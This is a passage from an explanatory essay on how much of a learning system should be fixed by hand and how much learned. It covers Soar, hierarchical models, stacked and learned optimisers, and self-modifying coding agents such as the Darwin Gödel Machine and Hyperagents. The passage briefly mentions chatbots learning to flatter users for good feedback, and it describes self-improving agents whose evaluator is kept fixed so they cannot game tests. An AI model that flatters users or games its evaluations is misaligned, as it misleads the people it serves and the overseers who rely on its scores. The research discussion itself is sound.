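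Byrnes's most specific argument is that an outer search can supply little of the design. He expects that an early AGI would need weeks or months, perhaps more than a year, to build an understanding of the world from scratch, and the outer search would have to wait that long to evaluate each version. If a trial shows only whether a change helped, it supplies at most one bit of information, so a search that runs one trial a month for five years gets at most 60 bits. Picking the best of 1,000 versions tested in parallel supplies only about 10 bits. Byrnes himself estimates "only dozens of bits". That is enough to tune the settings of a learning algorithm that people have written, but far too little to design an unfamiliar one.

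A commenter objected that a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a system learns to predict reward partly from its own later predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only a loss function, the formula that a learner tries to minimise. He said the function contained at most 104 bits of information and estimated that using it would take thousands of lines of handwritten code. The researchers had also designed the search so that it could express methods they already knew. Byrnes described the experiment fairly, though 104 bits is enough to specify one formula out of about 2 × 10³¹.

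Other commenters pointed out that a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so ordinary training had already produced a kind of learning algorithm that nobody wrote. Byrnes didn't count this as the kind of learning AGI needs, because he thought the model couldn't keep extending its knowledge indefinitely without further training. This narrows his claim and makes it easier to defend. He also expected learned learning algorithms to run slowly, since a network built to multiply matrices would sort a list far less efficiently than ordinary code. One commenter thought a well-chosen architecture would keep the slowdown well below tenfold, but neither had measured it.

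Byrnes argued from history that people had written every learning algorithm in use. That argument is now out of date, because automated searches have found learning rules that compete with handwritten ones. The argument about bits still applies to a search that starts with no knowledge and learns only from its trials. It applies much less to systems such as Hyperagents, in which a language model proposes the changes. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing about learning algorithms, so the trials are needed only to select among informed proposals.

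### How Soar ends a chain of impasses

Soar is a *cognitive architecture*, a general design for a system that reasons and acts. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing it in the early 1980s. They fixed the way it makes decisions and left most of its knowledge open, in the form of rules that programmers write or the system learns. The regress appears when the rules don't settle what to do next:

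1. Rules propose possible actions and may rank them.
2. A fixed procedure picks the highest-ranked action. If the rules leave several actions tied, Soar has reached an *impasse*.
3. Soar creates a subgoal of breaking the tie, and uses the same decision procedure to pursue it.
4. If it has no special knowledge about how to do this, default rules propose evaluating each action, for example by trying it out on an internal copy of the situation.
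5. Soar now has to decide which action to evaluate first. That could lead to another tie, then to a tie about how to break that one, and so on. The default rules prevent this by marking the evaluations as equally good, so Soar just picks one.
6. When the results break the original tie, Soar stores a new rule that will make the same choice directly next time.

The fifth step stops the regress with an arbitrary choice, which is acceptable because little depends on it. If three actions take a minute each to evaluate and Soar evaluates them all, the order makes no difference. If one result would be enough to decide, a bad order wastes at most two minutes, and a programmer who wants to save that time can add rules that rank the evaluations. Soar therefore needs only a harmless default for when its knowledge runs out, not a general theory of how to decide how to decide.

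### A controller that evolution sets

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that today's AI models learn almost nothing after release. People choose the data and decide when to switch from one kind of training to another. They propose replacing this arrangement with a system that has three parts. System A learns by observing, for example by predicting what will happen next in a video. System B learns by acting and seeing the results. System M, the meta-controller, monitors signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty to decide where to send data and which part should be learning.

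Systems A and B change throughout the agent's life, but System M doesn't. Its core is a fixed table that determines when to explore, when to plan and when to act. An outer loop modelled on evolution sets this table, along with the starting states of the other two systems:

genome → starting A, starting B, fixed M

during a life: next A, next B = update(M, A, B, environment)

across generations: choose the genome that gives the best results over whole lives

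People learn new ways of learning at school. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a fixed meta-controller, System M, can produce much the same effect as one that changes. If System M directs attention to a teacher's pointing or speech and passes on what the teacher highlights, Systems A and B can learn from instruction without any change to System M.

Dupoux and colleagues say people would handcraft only the environments and the fitness function, which scores each life, but people would also choose the division into three systems, the way a genome encodes them and the method of searching through genomes. The plan also has the bottleneck that Byrnes describes, because a whole life gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues think the loop would need millions of simulated lives, each learning from millions of data points, or at least 10¹² data points in all. They suggest starting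 with simple environments and gradually making them more varied. Their design is a blueprint that has not been tested in a working system, and they expect fully autonomous learners to be decades away.

Soar's designers wrote its defaults by hand, whereas Dupoux and colleagues want to find System M through evolutionary search and then freeze it. Both designs give the running system a decision procedure that it can't revise. Evolutionary search makes sense if nobody knows what the table should contain and simulating lives takes little enough compute. Otherwise, writing a first version by hand and correcting it would probably take much less work.

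### What a designer has to weigh

The amount of relevant data is the easiest consideration to quantify. In the example of the new program, nine runs were enough to match a guess that was off by 2 units, but matching a guess that was off by 1 would take 36. The relevant data is what the system will have before conditions change, which may be much less than the total it collects over its lifetime.

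Some wrong choices also do more harm than others. Getting Carmon and Hinder's step size wrong by a factor of 100 matters a great deal, but a factor of two matters little, so learning it to within a few per cent would be wasted effort. If the system might discover a mistake only by doing permanent damage, as with Kosoy's two buttons, a cautious handwritten choice may be better even when plenty of data would eventually arrive.

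Some choices stay right when the environment changes. Running the shortest job first minimizes the average wait whatever the jobs are, so a designer with that aim loses nothing by fixing the rule. The best value of *a* depends on the jobs, and a value that suits one machine may be poor on another. The rule is therefore a much better candidate for the fixed base than *a*, even though the choice of rule has larger consequences.

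Fixed rules are also more predictable. Engineers can test a fixed rule before release and know that it will treat the same inputs the same way afterwards, while a learned rule's behaviour depends on what has happened to the system since. Dupoux and colleagues accept that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended objectives, and suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it. A hospital might reasonably prefer a scheduler with a slightly longer average wait if its engineers can show that no urgent job will wait more than a second.

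Finally, other parts of a system may come to depend on a choice. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls this *generative entrenchment*. The more features of an organism develop from an earlier one, the more likely a change to the earlier one is to do damage, so evolution tends to preserve it. Wimsatt illustrates this with a combination lock in which the right setting for each dial depends on all the dials before it. Suppose the lock has ten dials with ten positions each, and a click signals when a dial is right. Someone who changes the last dial needs at most ten tries to open the lock again, but someone who changes the first to a new setting may need 90 tries to reset the other nine.

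Entrenchment can make it sensible to keep a mediocre choice, because replacing it would disrupt everything built on it. It is also a reason to choose more carefully in the first place. In the scheduler, the unit of time is deeply entrenched. If the designer records run lengths in whole seconds and later needs milliseconds, the stored forecasts, the error totals and the rule about the backup all have to change together. Hardly anything depends on the exact value of *a*, so the scheduler can keep adjusting it for as long as it runs.

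## Whether higher levels matter less than lower ones

However many levels a designer adds, they must choose the top settings by judgement, and may choose badly. If a setting's influence faded with each level above the task, a poor choice at a high enough level would do little harm.

### Information along a chain

Statisticians have studied the question using *hierarchical models*, in which the quantities at one level vary around a quantity at the next level up. A scheduler could use such a model to forecast how long programs will run. Level 1 would estimate a program's average run length. Level 2 would estimate the average for all of one user's programs, which helps with a program that has rarely run. Level 3 would estimate the average for all users.

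Suppose that a run differs from its program's average by random noise with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared deviation). Program averages vary around the user's average with a variance of 1, and user averages vary around the overall average in the same way. Independent variances add up, and the information in an observation is 1 divided by its variance:

| Level | Variance of one run around this average | Information in one run |
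|---|---|---|
| 1: the program | 1 | 1 |
| 2: the user | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3: all users | 3 | 1/3 |

In 1981 the statisticians Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot showed that this pattern is general. Under several standard measures, data carry no more information about a higher level than about the level below it. This is because a run depends on the user's average only through the program's average, so someone who already knew the program's average exactly would learn nothing more about the user by watching the program run.

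A designer's guess has less influence when it is fixed at a higher level. If the designer fixes the user's average by guesswork (level 2), the scheduler's best estimate for a program after one run is half the guess and half the observed run. If the designer instead fixes the average for all users (level 3), and the scheduler estimates everything below it, the guess gets a weight of 1/3. At level *k* the weight is 1/*k*, so a guess that is wrong by 6 units shifts the estimate by 3 units at level 2, by 2 at level 3 and by half a unit at level 12.

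Influence fades slowly in this chain, and only because each level can differ from the one above. If user averages had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, a guess at level 3 would still get a weight of about 0.498, so moving it up from level 2 would barely reduce its influence.

The fading also makes a bad guess harder to correct. Even after a million runs of one program, the information about the user's average stays just below 1, because the scheduler has data from only one of that user's programs. If the guess at level 3 was 6 units too high, the forecast for the user's next new program will still be about 3 units too high on average.

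### Optimisers that tune optimisers

Training a neural network by gradient descent requires a step size, which determines how far each adjustment goes. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, training fails. Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent*, let a second optimiser tune the step size while the first one trains the network. For a single weight *w*, a step size α and a second step size κ, each round is:

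next α = α − κ × (slope of the error with respect to α)

next *w* = *w* − next α × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

The slope with respect to α is minus the product of the last two slopes with respect to *w*. If those two have the same sign, the last step stopped short of the minimum, so α rises. If they have opposite signs, the step overshot and α falls.

Suppose the error is *w*²/2, so that the slope is *w* and the minimum is at 0. Training starts from *w* = 10 and α = 0.01, and α begins to change at the second step:

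| Step | *w* with α fixed | *w* with κ = 0.001 | *w* with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 9.80 | 8.82 | −970 |
| 3 | 9.70 | 7.09 | −9.2 million |

A small κ speeds up training, but a κ of 1 ruins it within two steps. Someone still has to choose κ, but a third optimiser can tune it by the same method, with its own step size, and so on. Deriving the formulas by hand would soon become impractical, so Chandra and colleagues use automatic differentiation, in which software traces a calculation backwards to find how the error depends on each number in it. Their optimiser program accepts another optimiser as a setting, so a stack can have any height. The top step size and the form of the update rule stay fixed, and a person also chooses the starting value of every lower step size.

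In an earlier version of the work, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. With a fixed step size of 0.01 it got 77.5 per cent right, and with a second optimiser, also starting at 0.01, it got 88.4 per cent. They then built taller stacks in which every level had the same starting step size. Each additional level made the results roughly ten times less sensitive to that starting value, until the improvement levelled off after five or six levels.

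This is good evidence that sensitivity to the top setting can fade, but it faded only for settings that were too low. No stack did well when the starting step size was above 100. In the table, a weight that moves too slowly still provides useful slopes, whereas one that jumps to −970 makes the next correction far too large as well. In the 2022 version, Chandra and colleagues list as a limitation that training diverges before the upper levels can help if the initial settings are far too high.

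The later experiments used larger networks, and each additional level added only 1 to 2 per cent to the running time. In one test, a network already trained on photographs had to learn a new collection of them. With a fixed step size of one millionth it got 91.5 per cent wrong, and a second optimiser reduced that to 11 per cent. Another network learned to predict the next character in Tolstoy's writing. Its score is perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better:

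| Starting step size | Perplexity with a fixed step size | Perplexity with a second optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (too low) | 8.71 | 6.51 |
| 0.002 (an expert's choice) | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| 0.01 (too high) | 5.77 | 5.45 |

The second optimiser made up for most of the damage from a bad start, but a network that started too low still did clearly worse than one with the expert's setting.

The taller stacks also needed more manual setup than the headline result suggests. On the larger networks, training diverged if the upper levels started with step sizes that were too large, so Chandra and colleagues used two sets of starting values. When the lowest step size was 0.0001 or less, the three levels above it started at 100, 1 and 0.01. When it was 0.001 or more, they started at 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Anyone setting up such a stack therefore has to know roughly whether the lowest step size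 is too small, which is much of what the stack was meant to determine.

In 2018, Wu and others described a different limitation, *short-horizon bias*, in a related method. Tuning a step size by its immediate effect on the error favours small steps, which quickly reduce noise but make slower progress over a whole training run. All the optimisers in Chandra and colleagues' stacks respond to the current error, so there is no obvious reason why another level would correct this bias. The bias doesn't always do much harm, though. On a standard set of small photographs, experts had divided the step size by ten after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. A second optimiser learned a very similar schedule and matched the final error.

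### The blessing of abstraction

The chain had one program and one user, but a user may have many programs. Suppose the scheduler has data from 100 of them, each run once, with the same variances as before. Each run differs from the user's average with a variance of 2, so the mean of all 100 runs has a variance of 0.02. For any one program, the scheduler has a single run with a variance of 1. It can therefore estimate the user's average far more precisely than the average of any one program.

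The amount of information depends on where the runs come from:

| Information about | One run | 100 runs of one program | One run of each of 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program's average, from its own runs | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| The user's average | 0.5 | 0.99 | 50 |
| The average for all users | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A single run always gives less information about a higher level than about a lower one, but more runs can provide information about the higher level. This is consistent with Goel and DeGroot's result, which compares the user's average with all 100 program averages together, not with just one of them.

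The bottom row matters most for a designer. All 100 programs in that row belong to one user, so the information about users in general stays below 1, however many programs that user has. Pooling helps a level only when there are many separate cases just below it. The top level of a system often has very few such cases, since a designer may have only one scheduler on one machine.

With enough cases, learning the general fact is nearly as good as being given it. The scheduler's estimate for a program after one run has a variance of 0.5 if the designer supplies the user's exact average, and 0.505 if the scheduler has to learn that average from the 100 programs.

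Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, found the same effect in a simulated learner and called it the *blessing of abstraction*. The learner observed 50 systems of four variables each and had to work out which variables affected which. It also had to learn a general theory of causes by choosing among 691 combinations of logical laws. The correct theory described interventions, which are variables that no others in the system affect and that affect at most one other variable.

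In most runs the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it identified the systems' structures as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. The number of candidates doesn't explain why the theory was easier to learn than the structures, since each system had only 543 possible structures. When Goodman and colleagues kept the total number of observations the same but spread them over different numbers of systems, learning was very slow with five systems and fast with many, even if the learner saw each one only a few times.

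The effect depends on how similar the cases are. Samuel Gershman (2017) points out that if cases vary widely around the general rule, pooling them helps the higher level little, and noise between the rule and the data can then slow learning of the rule. In an experiment with people, he produced both fast and slow learning of abstract knowledge by changing how widely the cases varied.

The scheduler example shows where the order switches. With *N* programs, *n* runs of each and a variance of *B* between programs, the scheduler knows the user's average more precisely than a program's own average as long as

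*N* > *nB* + 1

With 100 programs and *B* = 1, the general fact stays ahead until each program has run 99 times. With *B* = 99, the general fact has no advantage even after one run each. So general knowledge is ahead when there are many similar cases with little data on each, and specific knowledge overtakes it as that data grows.

### When a bad choice at the top lasts

Suppose the designer fixes the user's average instead of letting the scheduler learn it, and sets it 4 units off. After one run of a program, this error shifts the estimate by 2 units, and the expected squared error is 4.5. A scheduler that used only that run and ignored the other programs would have an expected squared error of 1. The designer's guess is therefore worse than having no second level, as would be any guess that is off by more than about 1.4 units.

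This harm fades if the program keeps running. After nine runs the guess has a weight of 1/10, so it shifts the estimate by 0.4 units. The benefit of a good higher level fades in the same way. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2025) compares models with and without an additional level and finds that the advantage disappears as each group's own sample grows. But a user who keeps writing new programs gets the full 4-unit error on the first run of each.

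Other mistakes don't fade. If the designer assumes that all of a user's programs have the same average, the scheduler will forecast each program with the mean of all runs. With many programs, its squared error averages about 1 after one run each and still about 1 after a million, because the model can't represent the differences between programs. A strong assumption does only temporary harm if it leaves the right answer some probability. If that probability starts at 1 in 1,000 and each observation doubles the odds, ten observations bring it to about even. No number of observations will raise a probability that starts at zero.

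The simulated learner of causes avoided this problem because Goodman and colleagues had made sure that the correct theory was among the 691. They also gave the learner a logical language, a method of inference and features of the variables that might help it spot interventions. Features that picked out only half of the interventions were enough to get it started, but learning was extremely slow when no feature helped. Because of the blessing of abstraction, the researchers did not have to build in the theory, but the learner still depended on what they had built in at the levels above and below the theory.

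A designer can also go wrong by assuming too little connection between cases. Lockhart (2019), in *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors*, warns that treating many parameters as independent makes it hard to learn from data. If a scheduler treats every program as unrelated to the rest, the 100 programs it has already seen don't help it with a new one, as in the no-free-lunch example.

Statisticians have often relied on the idea that top-level choices matter little. In *Choice of Hierarchical Priors*, Berger and Strawderman (1996) agree that these choices usually affect the answer less than other parts of a model do, but say the effect can still be substantial, especially when there are few groups for each top-level setting. They show that one common choice, treating every possible variance between groups as equally likely, typically gives an *inadmissible* estimate, meaning that some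 other method never has a larger expected error and sometimes has a smaller one.

Berger, Strawderman and Tang (2005), in *Posterior propriety and admissibility of hyperpriors in normal hierarchical models*, warn that the effects of casual choices can multiply as the number of top-level settings grows. In some cases the model gives no valid answer. For example, a designer with no idea how much programs differ might give equal weight to every tenfold range of variances (0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and so on down). There are infinitely many such ranges near zero, and the data can't rule out very small variances, so the total weight stays infinite and the model can't turn it into probabilities.

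High-level settings are also harder to choose well because they often have no obvious practical meaning, as *Reference Bayesian analysis for hierarchical models* (2019) notes. An administrator may know how long a backup takes but have no opinion about the variance between users' averages. *Hierarchical priors*, part of the guide to the statistical software Stan, recommends using as much prior knowledge at the top as at lower levels, partly because a top-level setting often governs only a few quantities, which can do little to correct it. For the scheduler, even a rough limit would help. If no program on the machine has ever run for more than an hour, averages that differ by days should get very little weight, but more than zero.

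## Whether learned learning rules beat fixed ones

Researchers have compared learned learning procedures with handmade ones on the same tasks. A fair comparison must count the resources used to train the learned procedure and to tune the handmade one, and must include tasks that neither was trained or tuned on. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

### Learned optimisers

When a neural network trains, an optimiser uses the slopes of the error to change the weights. The usual handmade optimiser is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which uses running averages of each weight's recent slopes and of their squares to set how far that weight moves. The stacked optimisers only tuned step sizes within a handmade formula, whereas a learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network. Researchers let this small network train other networks, then adjust it so that those networks learn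 faster.

The most ambitious attempt was VeLO, which Metz and others built in 2022. Its training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), about ten times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3. VeLO chose its own step sizes and beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks, but Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky report in *Celo2* (2026) that it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. If VeLO had saved a tenth of the computing in every training run, it would have had to train 100 models of GPT-3's size to save as much computing as its own training used, and GPT-3 is nearly 300 times the size at which VeLO began to fail.

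In Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues' optimiser, much less is learned. A small network takes a summary of each weight's recent slopes and outputs a proposed change. Fixed formulas then process the proposed changes and scale them to a standard size. AdamW updates some of the parameters, and the user chooses the step size and how it changes over the run.

Training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and used four image-recognition tasks, with 8-by-8-pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in Celo2's own training, and it beat VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. On a large image-recognition task, Celo2 reached VeLO's final error in about half the steps, and on Atari video games it did about as well as AdamW.

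The handmade parts may be why the learned part works so far from its training tasks. An earlier version, Celo, also learned its step-size schedule and failed on large tasks. Moudgil and colleagues blame the learned schedule, which is plausible, since a good schedule depends on how long a run lasts and the training runs were short. But Celo2 also scales its updates differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

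Muon, a handmade rule from 2024, is now a stronger rival to learned rules than AdamW. It adjusts each table of weights as a whole so that a few directions of change don't dominate the rest. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) gives Celo2's learned rule a better training procedure and reports that it beats well-tuned AdamW on every task. The resulting rule also had a lower error than Muon on language models of two sizes, but Muon had the lowest error on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Celo2 borrows one of its fixed formulas from Muon, so the learned rule's roughly equal performance is partly due to handmade design.

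The same work found that learned optimisers need much stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW, which does worse when the augmentation is stronger. A comparison that changes only the optimiser could therefore unfairly favour either one.

Tuning handmade optimisers also takes computing time. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), finding good settings for AdamW on one image task took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, while training the learned optimiser took 0.87 GPU-hours in total. The learned optimiser also worked on other tasks without retraining. Although its training runs lasted only 160 steps, it beat Adam on one small language model after 250,000 updates and matched Adam on another. These results are a good argument for using learned optimisers on many small, varied tasks. For a laboratory that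 trains one very large model, the comparison with Muon matters more.

### A discovered rule for learning from rewards

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published a reinforcement-learning rule found by a search. They replaced the formula by which an agent learns from its actions and rewards with a neural network, the *meta-network*. A population of agents learned to play Atari games with the current version of the rule. The search then calculated a *meta-gradient*, which estimates how a small change in the rule would have improved the agents' learning, and used it to adjust the meta-network. The agents then learned again with the new version.

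The final rule did better than several human-designed rules, both on the games used in the search and on some benchmarks the search had never used. It also improved with more computing and more kinds of training environment. Part of Byrnes's argument about bits doesn't apply to this search, because a meta-gradient estimates how every number in the rule should change, which is far more information than whether the last trial went well.

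Joel Lehman, who works on open-ended search, thinks the main advance was a new way for a network to express a reinforcement-learning rule, which determined the set of rules the search could find. That set had to be broad enough to contain new ideas, but narrow and smooth enough for the search to make progress in small steps. Because people chose the set, it excluded any radically different conception of reinforcement learning, and Lehman thinks extending it would take new human insight.

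The search also relied on a reward supplied in advance. Lehman points out that choosing a good reward is one of the hardest problems in the field. For example, chatbots rewarded for good feedback can learn to flatter their users. He also doubts that a single series of small, tested improvements will lead to endless invention. He suggests that language models that write code might explore more like a community of researchers, but says it is hard to predict which approach will succeed.

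### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses language models in this way to improve a coding agent, which is a program that gives a language model instructions and tools for working on software. The model itself never changes. The process is as follows:

1. People write a first agent, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, and put it in an archive.
2. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
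3. A language model reads the parent's code and test logs and proposes one improvement, following a handwritten prompt that never changes.
4. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code.
5. The copy takes a set of programming tests. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Agents can change how they carry out a proposal but not how the system arrives at one, so the improver is partly editable. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results after 80 rounds. SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

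| Version | SWE-bench Verified, per cent solved | Polyglot (50 tasks), per cent solved |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20 | 14 |
| Full system | 50 | 38 |
| Fixed improver (the first agent makes every change) | 39 | 28 |
| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7 | 30 |
| No archive | 23 | 14 |

With a fixed improver, the system still made 19 of the 30 points of progress on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting the improver change added the remaining 11 and 10 points. Choosing parents greedily reduced progress about as much as fixing the improver did, and removing the archive reduced it far more. Much of the system's success therefore came from top-level parts that people designed, namely the archive and the rule for choosing parents.

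The agents changed their own code so that they could view a range of lines instead of a whole file, try again after producing an empty patch, and write several patches and pick the best. The details of a change mattered as much as the idea behind it. Two agents both tried to make finer edits possible, but one solved 23.3 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the other 40.5 per cent.

Some of this progress carried over to other tests. The first agent solved 14.2 per cent of the full Polyglot set, the best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9 per cent, and the best agent from the Polyglot search solved 30.7 per cent. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

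### An improver that can rewrite all of its own code

An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests reward good improvers. Zhang and colleagues note that this wouldn't work if the task were writing poetry. Their Hyperagents system (March 2026, revised in November) drops the fixed prompt in step 3 and lets each program edit its improver as well as its task agent, which solves the tasks. The improver's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code.

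They tested it on two tasks outside ordinary programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, and a simulated four-legged robot then learns from that reward. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used about 84 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), of which 33 million went on self-modification and the rest on testing. The table gives the median of five runs, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets:

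| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Editable improver, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
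| Handmade solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Most of the gap between 0.710 and 0.0 in paper review may come from correcting the answer format. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. At one point in the search, an agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time, so an agent with the right format and no judgement would score about 0.5. Still, the fixed improver failed to correct the format in at least three of its five runs, which counts against it.

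Robot reward design is a better test, because the first agent sometimes produced a working reward function. The editable improver reached 0.372 and the fixed one 0.213, and their intervals don't overlap. The solutions also differed, and agents with the editable improver nearly always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump. A reward for height alone teaches it to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348.

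The comparison with the hand-customised version is harder to interpret. People had fixed its prompt, but its agents could still change how they carried out proposals, so it wasn't a wholly fixed improver. It scored lower than the editable version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only five pairs of runs, a difference can't be significant on the test Zhang and colleagues used unless the same version scores higher in all five, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The clearest advantage of the editable version is that nobody had to write a new prompt for each kind of task.

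In coding, the editable version did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. With the same models and 80 rounds, it gained slightly more on the full Polyglot set but finished slightly lower, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent while the older system rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The older system's prompt was written for coding, so this suggests that a general editable improver can replace a good specialised one but will not necessarily improve on it.

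### Moving the improver to a new task

A system might score well because it found a good task agent by luck, without getting any better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by carrying over the task agent, the improver, both or neither from the evolved programs to a new task. The new task was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They then ran 50 rounds in which the improver stayed fixed.

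| Part carried over | Gain in each of the five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0, 0, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the strongest evidence that a system can learn to improve agents. The starting scores were again zero because of the output format, which inflates all the gains, but every version faced the same problem and only those with an evolved improver solved it reliably. The evolved improver was fixed throughout this test, so the result supports learning an improver and then freezing it at least as much as it supports leaving it editable.

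Over a longer search, the advantage nearly disappeared. After 200 rounds with an editable improver, programs that started from the evolved ones scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The evolved improver seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final score. A human-written grader scored 0.670. Starting from that grader and an evolved improver, the system reached 0.700 and, on the full set of problems, raised the grader's accuracy from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

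The evolved improvers kept notes on what had worked and planned around the number of rounds left. One wrote code that checked for lopsided answers, and after it flagged the agent that accepted nearly every paper, accuracy rose from 49 to 63 per cent. Another wrote a tool that checked whether scores were rising by comparing the average of the last five results with the average of the five before. The scheduler used the same kind of window, but here a program chose its length.

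### Letting the system choose its own parents

In the main experiments, the agents could rewrite their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and use of the language model. Zhang and colleagues kept the model itself, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the rule for picking parents fixed. They did this for safety, to stop agents from gaming the tests, and to keep the runs comparable. They accept that every working system has some fixed boundary and describe their design as moving it outward.

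They also tried making one of these parts editable. The handmade rule gives each agent in the archive a weight and picks parents in proportion to it:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1/(1 + number of working offspring)

The midpoint is the average score of the three best agents. If that average is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.12, so the system tries weaker agents once it has explored the strong ones.

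In the trial, the system began by picking parents at random, and agents could rewrite this rule. The newest agent's version always applied, however well or badly that agent had scored. Averaged over paper review and robot reward design, the results were:

| Rule for picking parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 |
| Handmade | 0.532 |

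None of the differences was significant. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of a standard method that gives a bonus to options the system has seldom tried. Later they added more bonuses, and some increased exploration by 40 per cent when scores stopped varying. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this complexity made the rules too sensitive. The handmade rule was a strong baseline, since it came from earlier research on the same kind of search. A designer without such a rule might gain from letting the system look for one, but this trial gives no reason to replace a good existing rule.

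Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, even with an editable improver. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may have caused this, and say that their results don't establish self-improvement that speeds up or continues without limit.

### Improvement without task scores

Testing used about 60 per cent of the tokens in the 100-round Hyperagents runs. Two projects from autumn 2026 removed task scores from the search.

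In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent edits a copy of itself after reading records of how earlier versions edited themselves, including failed attempts. The copy then makes the next change. Two lines of agents develop in parallel for ten generations, and each can read the other's latest record. The agents can change all their own code, but the model, the loop that runs it and the limits on its use stay fixed. People also wrote the instructions for the search and refined them in trial runs.

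Yang and colleagues compared this with a version in which the first agent made every change. The scores are averages for the final agents of the two lines, on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | GPT-5.6 models, per cent solved | DeepSeek V4 models, per cent solved |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Fixed improver | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Editable improver | 76.2 | 86.7 |

The editable improver was ahead by 1.7 and 2.9 percentage points, or two to four tasks out of 120. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance could explain the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, one line of agents improved from 43.8 to 55.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 and from 65.2 to 73.0 per cent with DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues didn't test a fixed improver there, so we can't tell whether the editable one was responsible for these larger gains.

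The case for their method is stronger on cost. Its searches cost $6.52 in computing with GPT-5.6 and $4.03 with DeepSeek, while searches guided by task scores cost $7.53 to $12.35 and achieved broadly similar results. The changes also helped other models. Agents from the GPT-5.6 search solved 83.3 and 85.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks when run on DeepSeek, compared with 81.7 per cent for the first agent.

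One of the changes, a tool for reading long records of earlier edits, helped only with self-modification. The GPT-5.6 agents wrote the tool and refined it over several generations, but the final agents did not use it on any of the 269 test tasks. A search that kept only changes that immediately improved task scores would not have kept it.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE. In each round, a language model proposes seven improvements to the current agent and makes each one in a separate copy. It then compares the seven programs and builds a new agent from the changes that work well together. Fixed checks test whether the new agent runs and uses its tools correctly, but not how well it solves problems.

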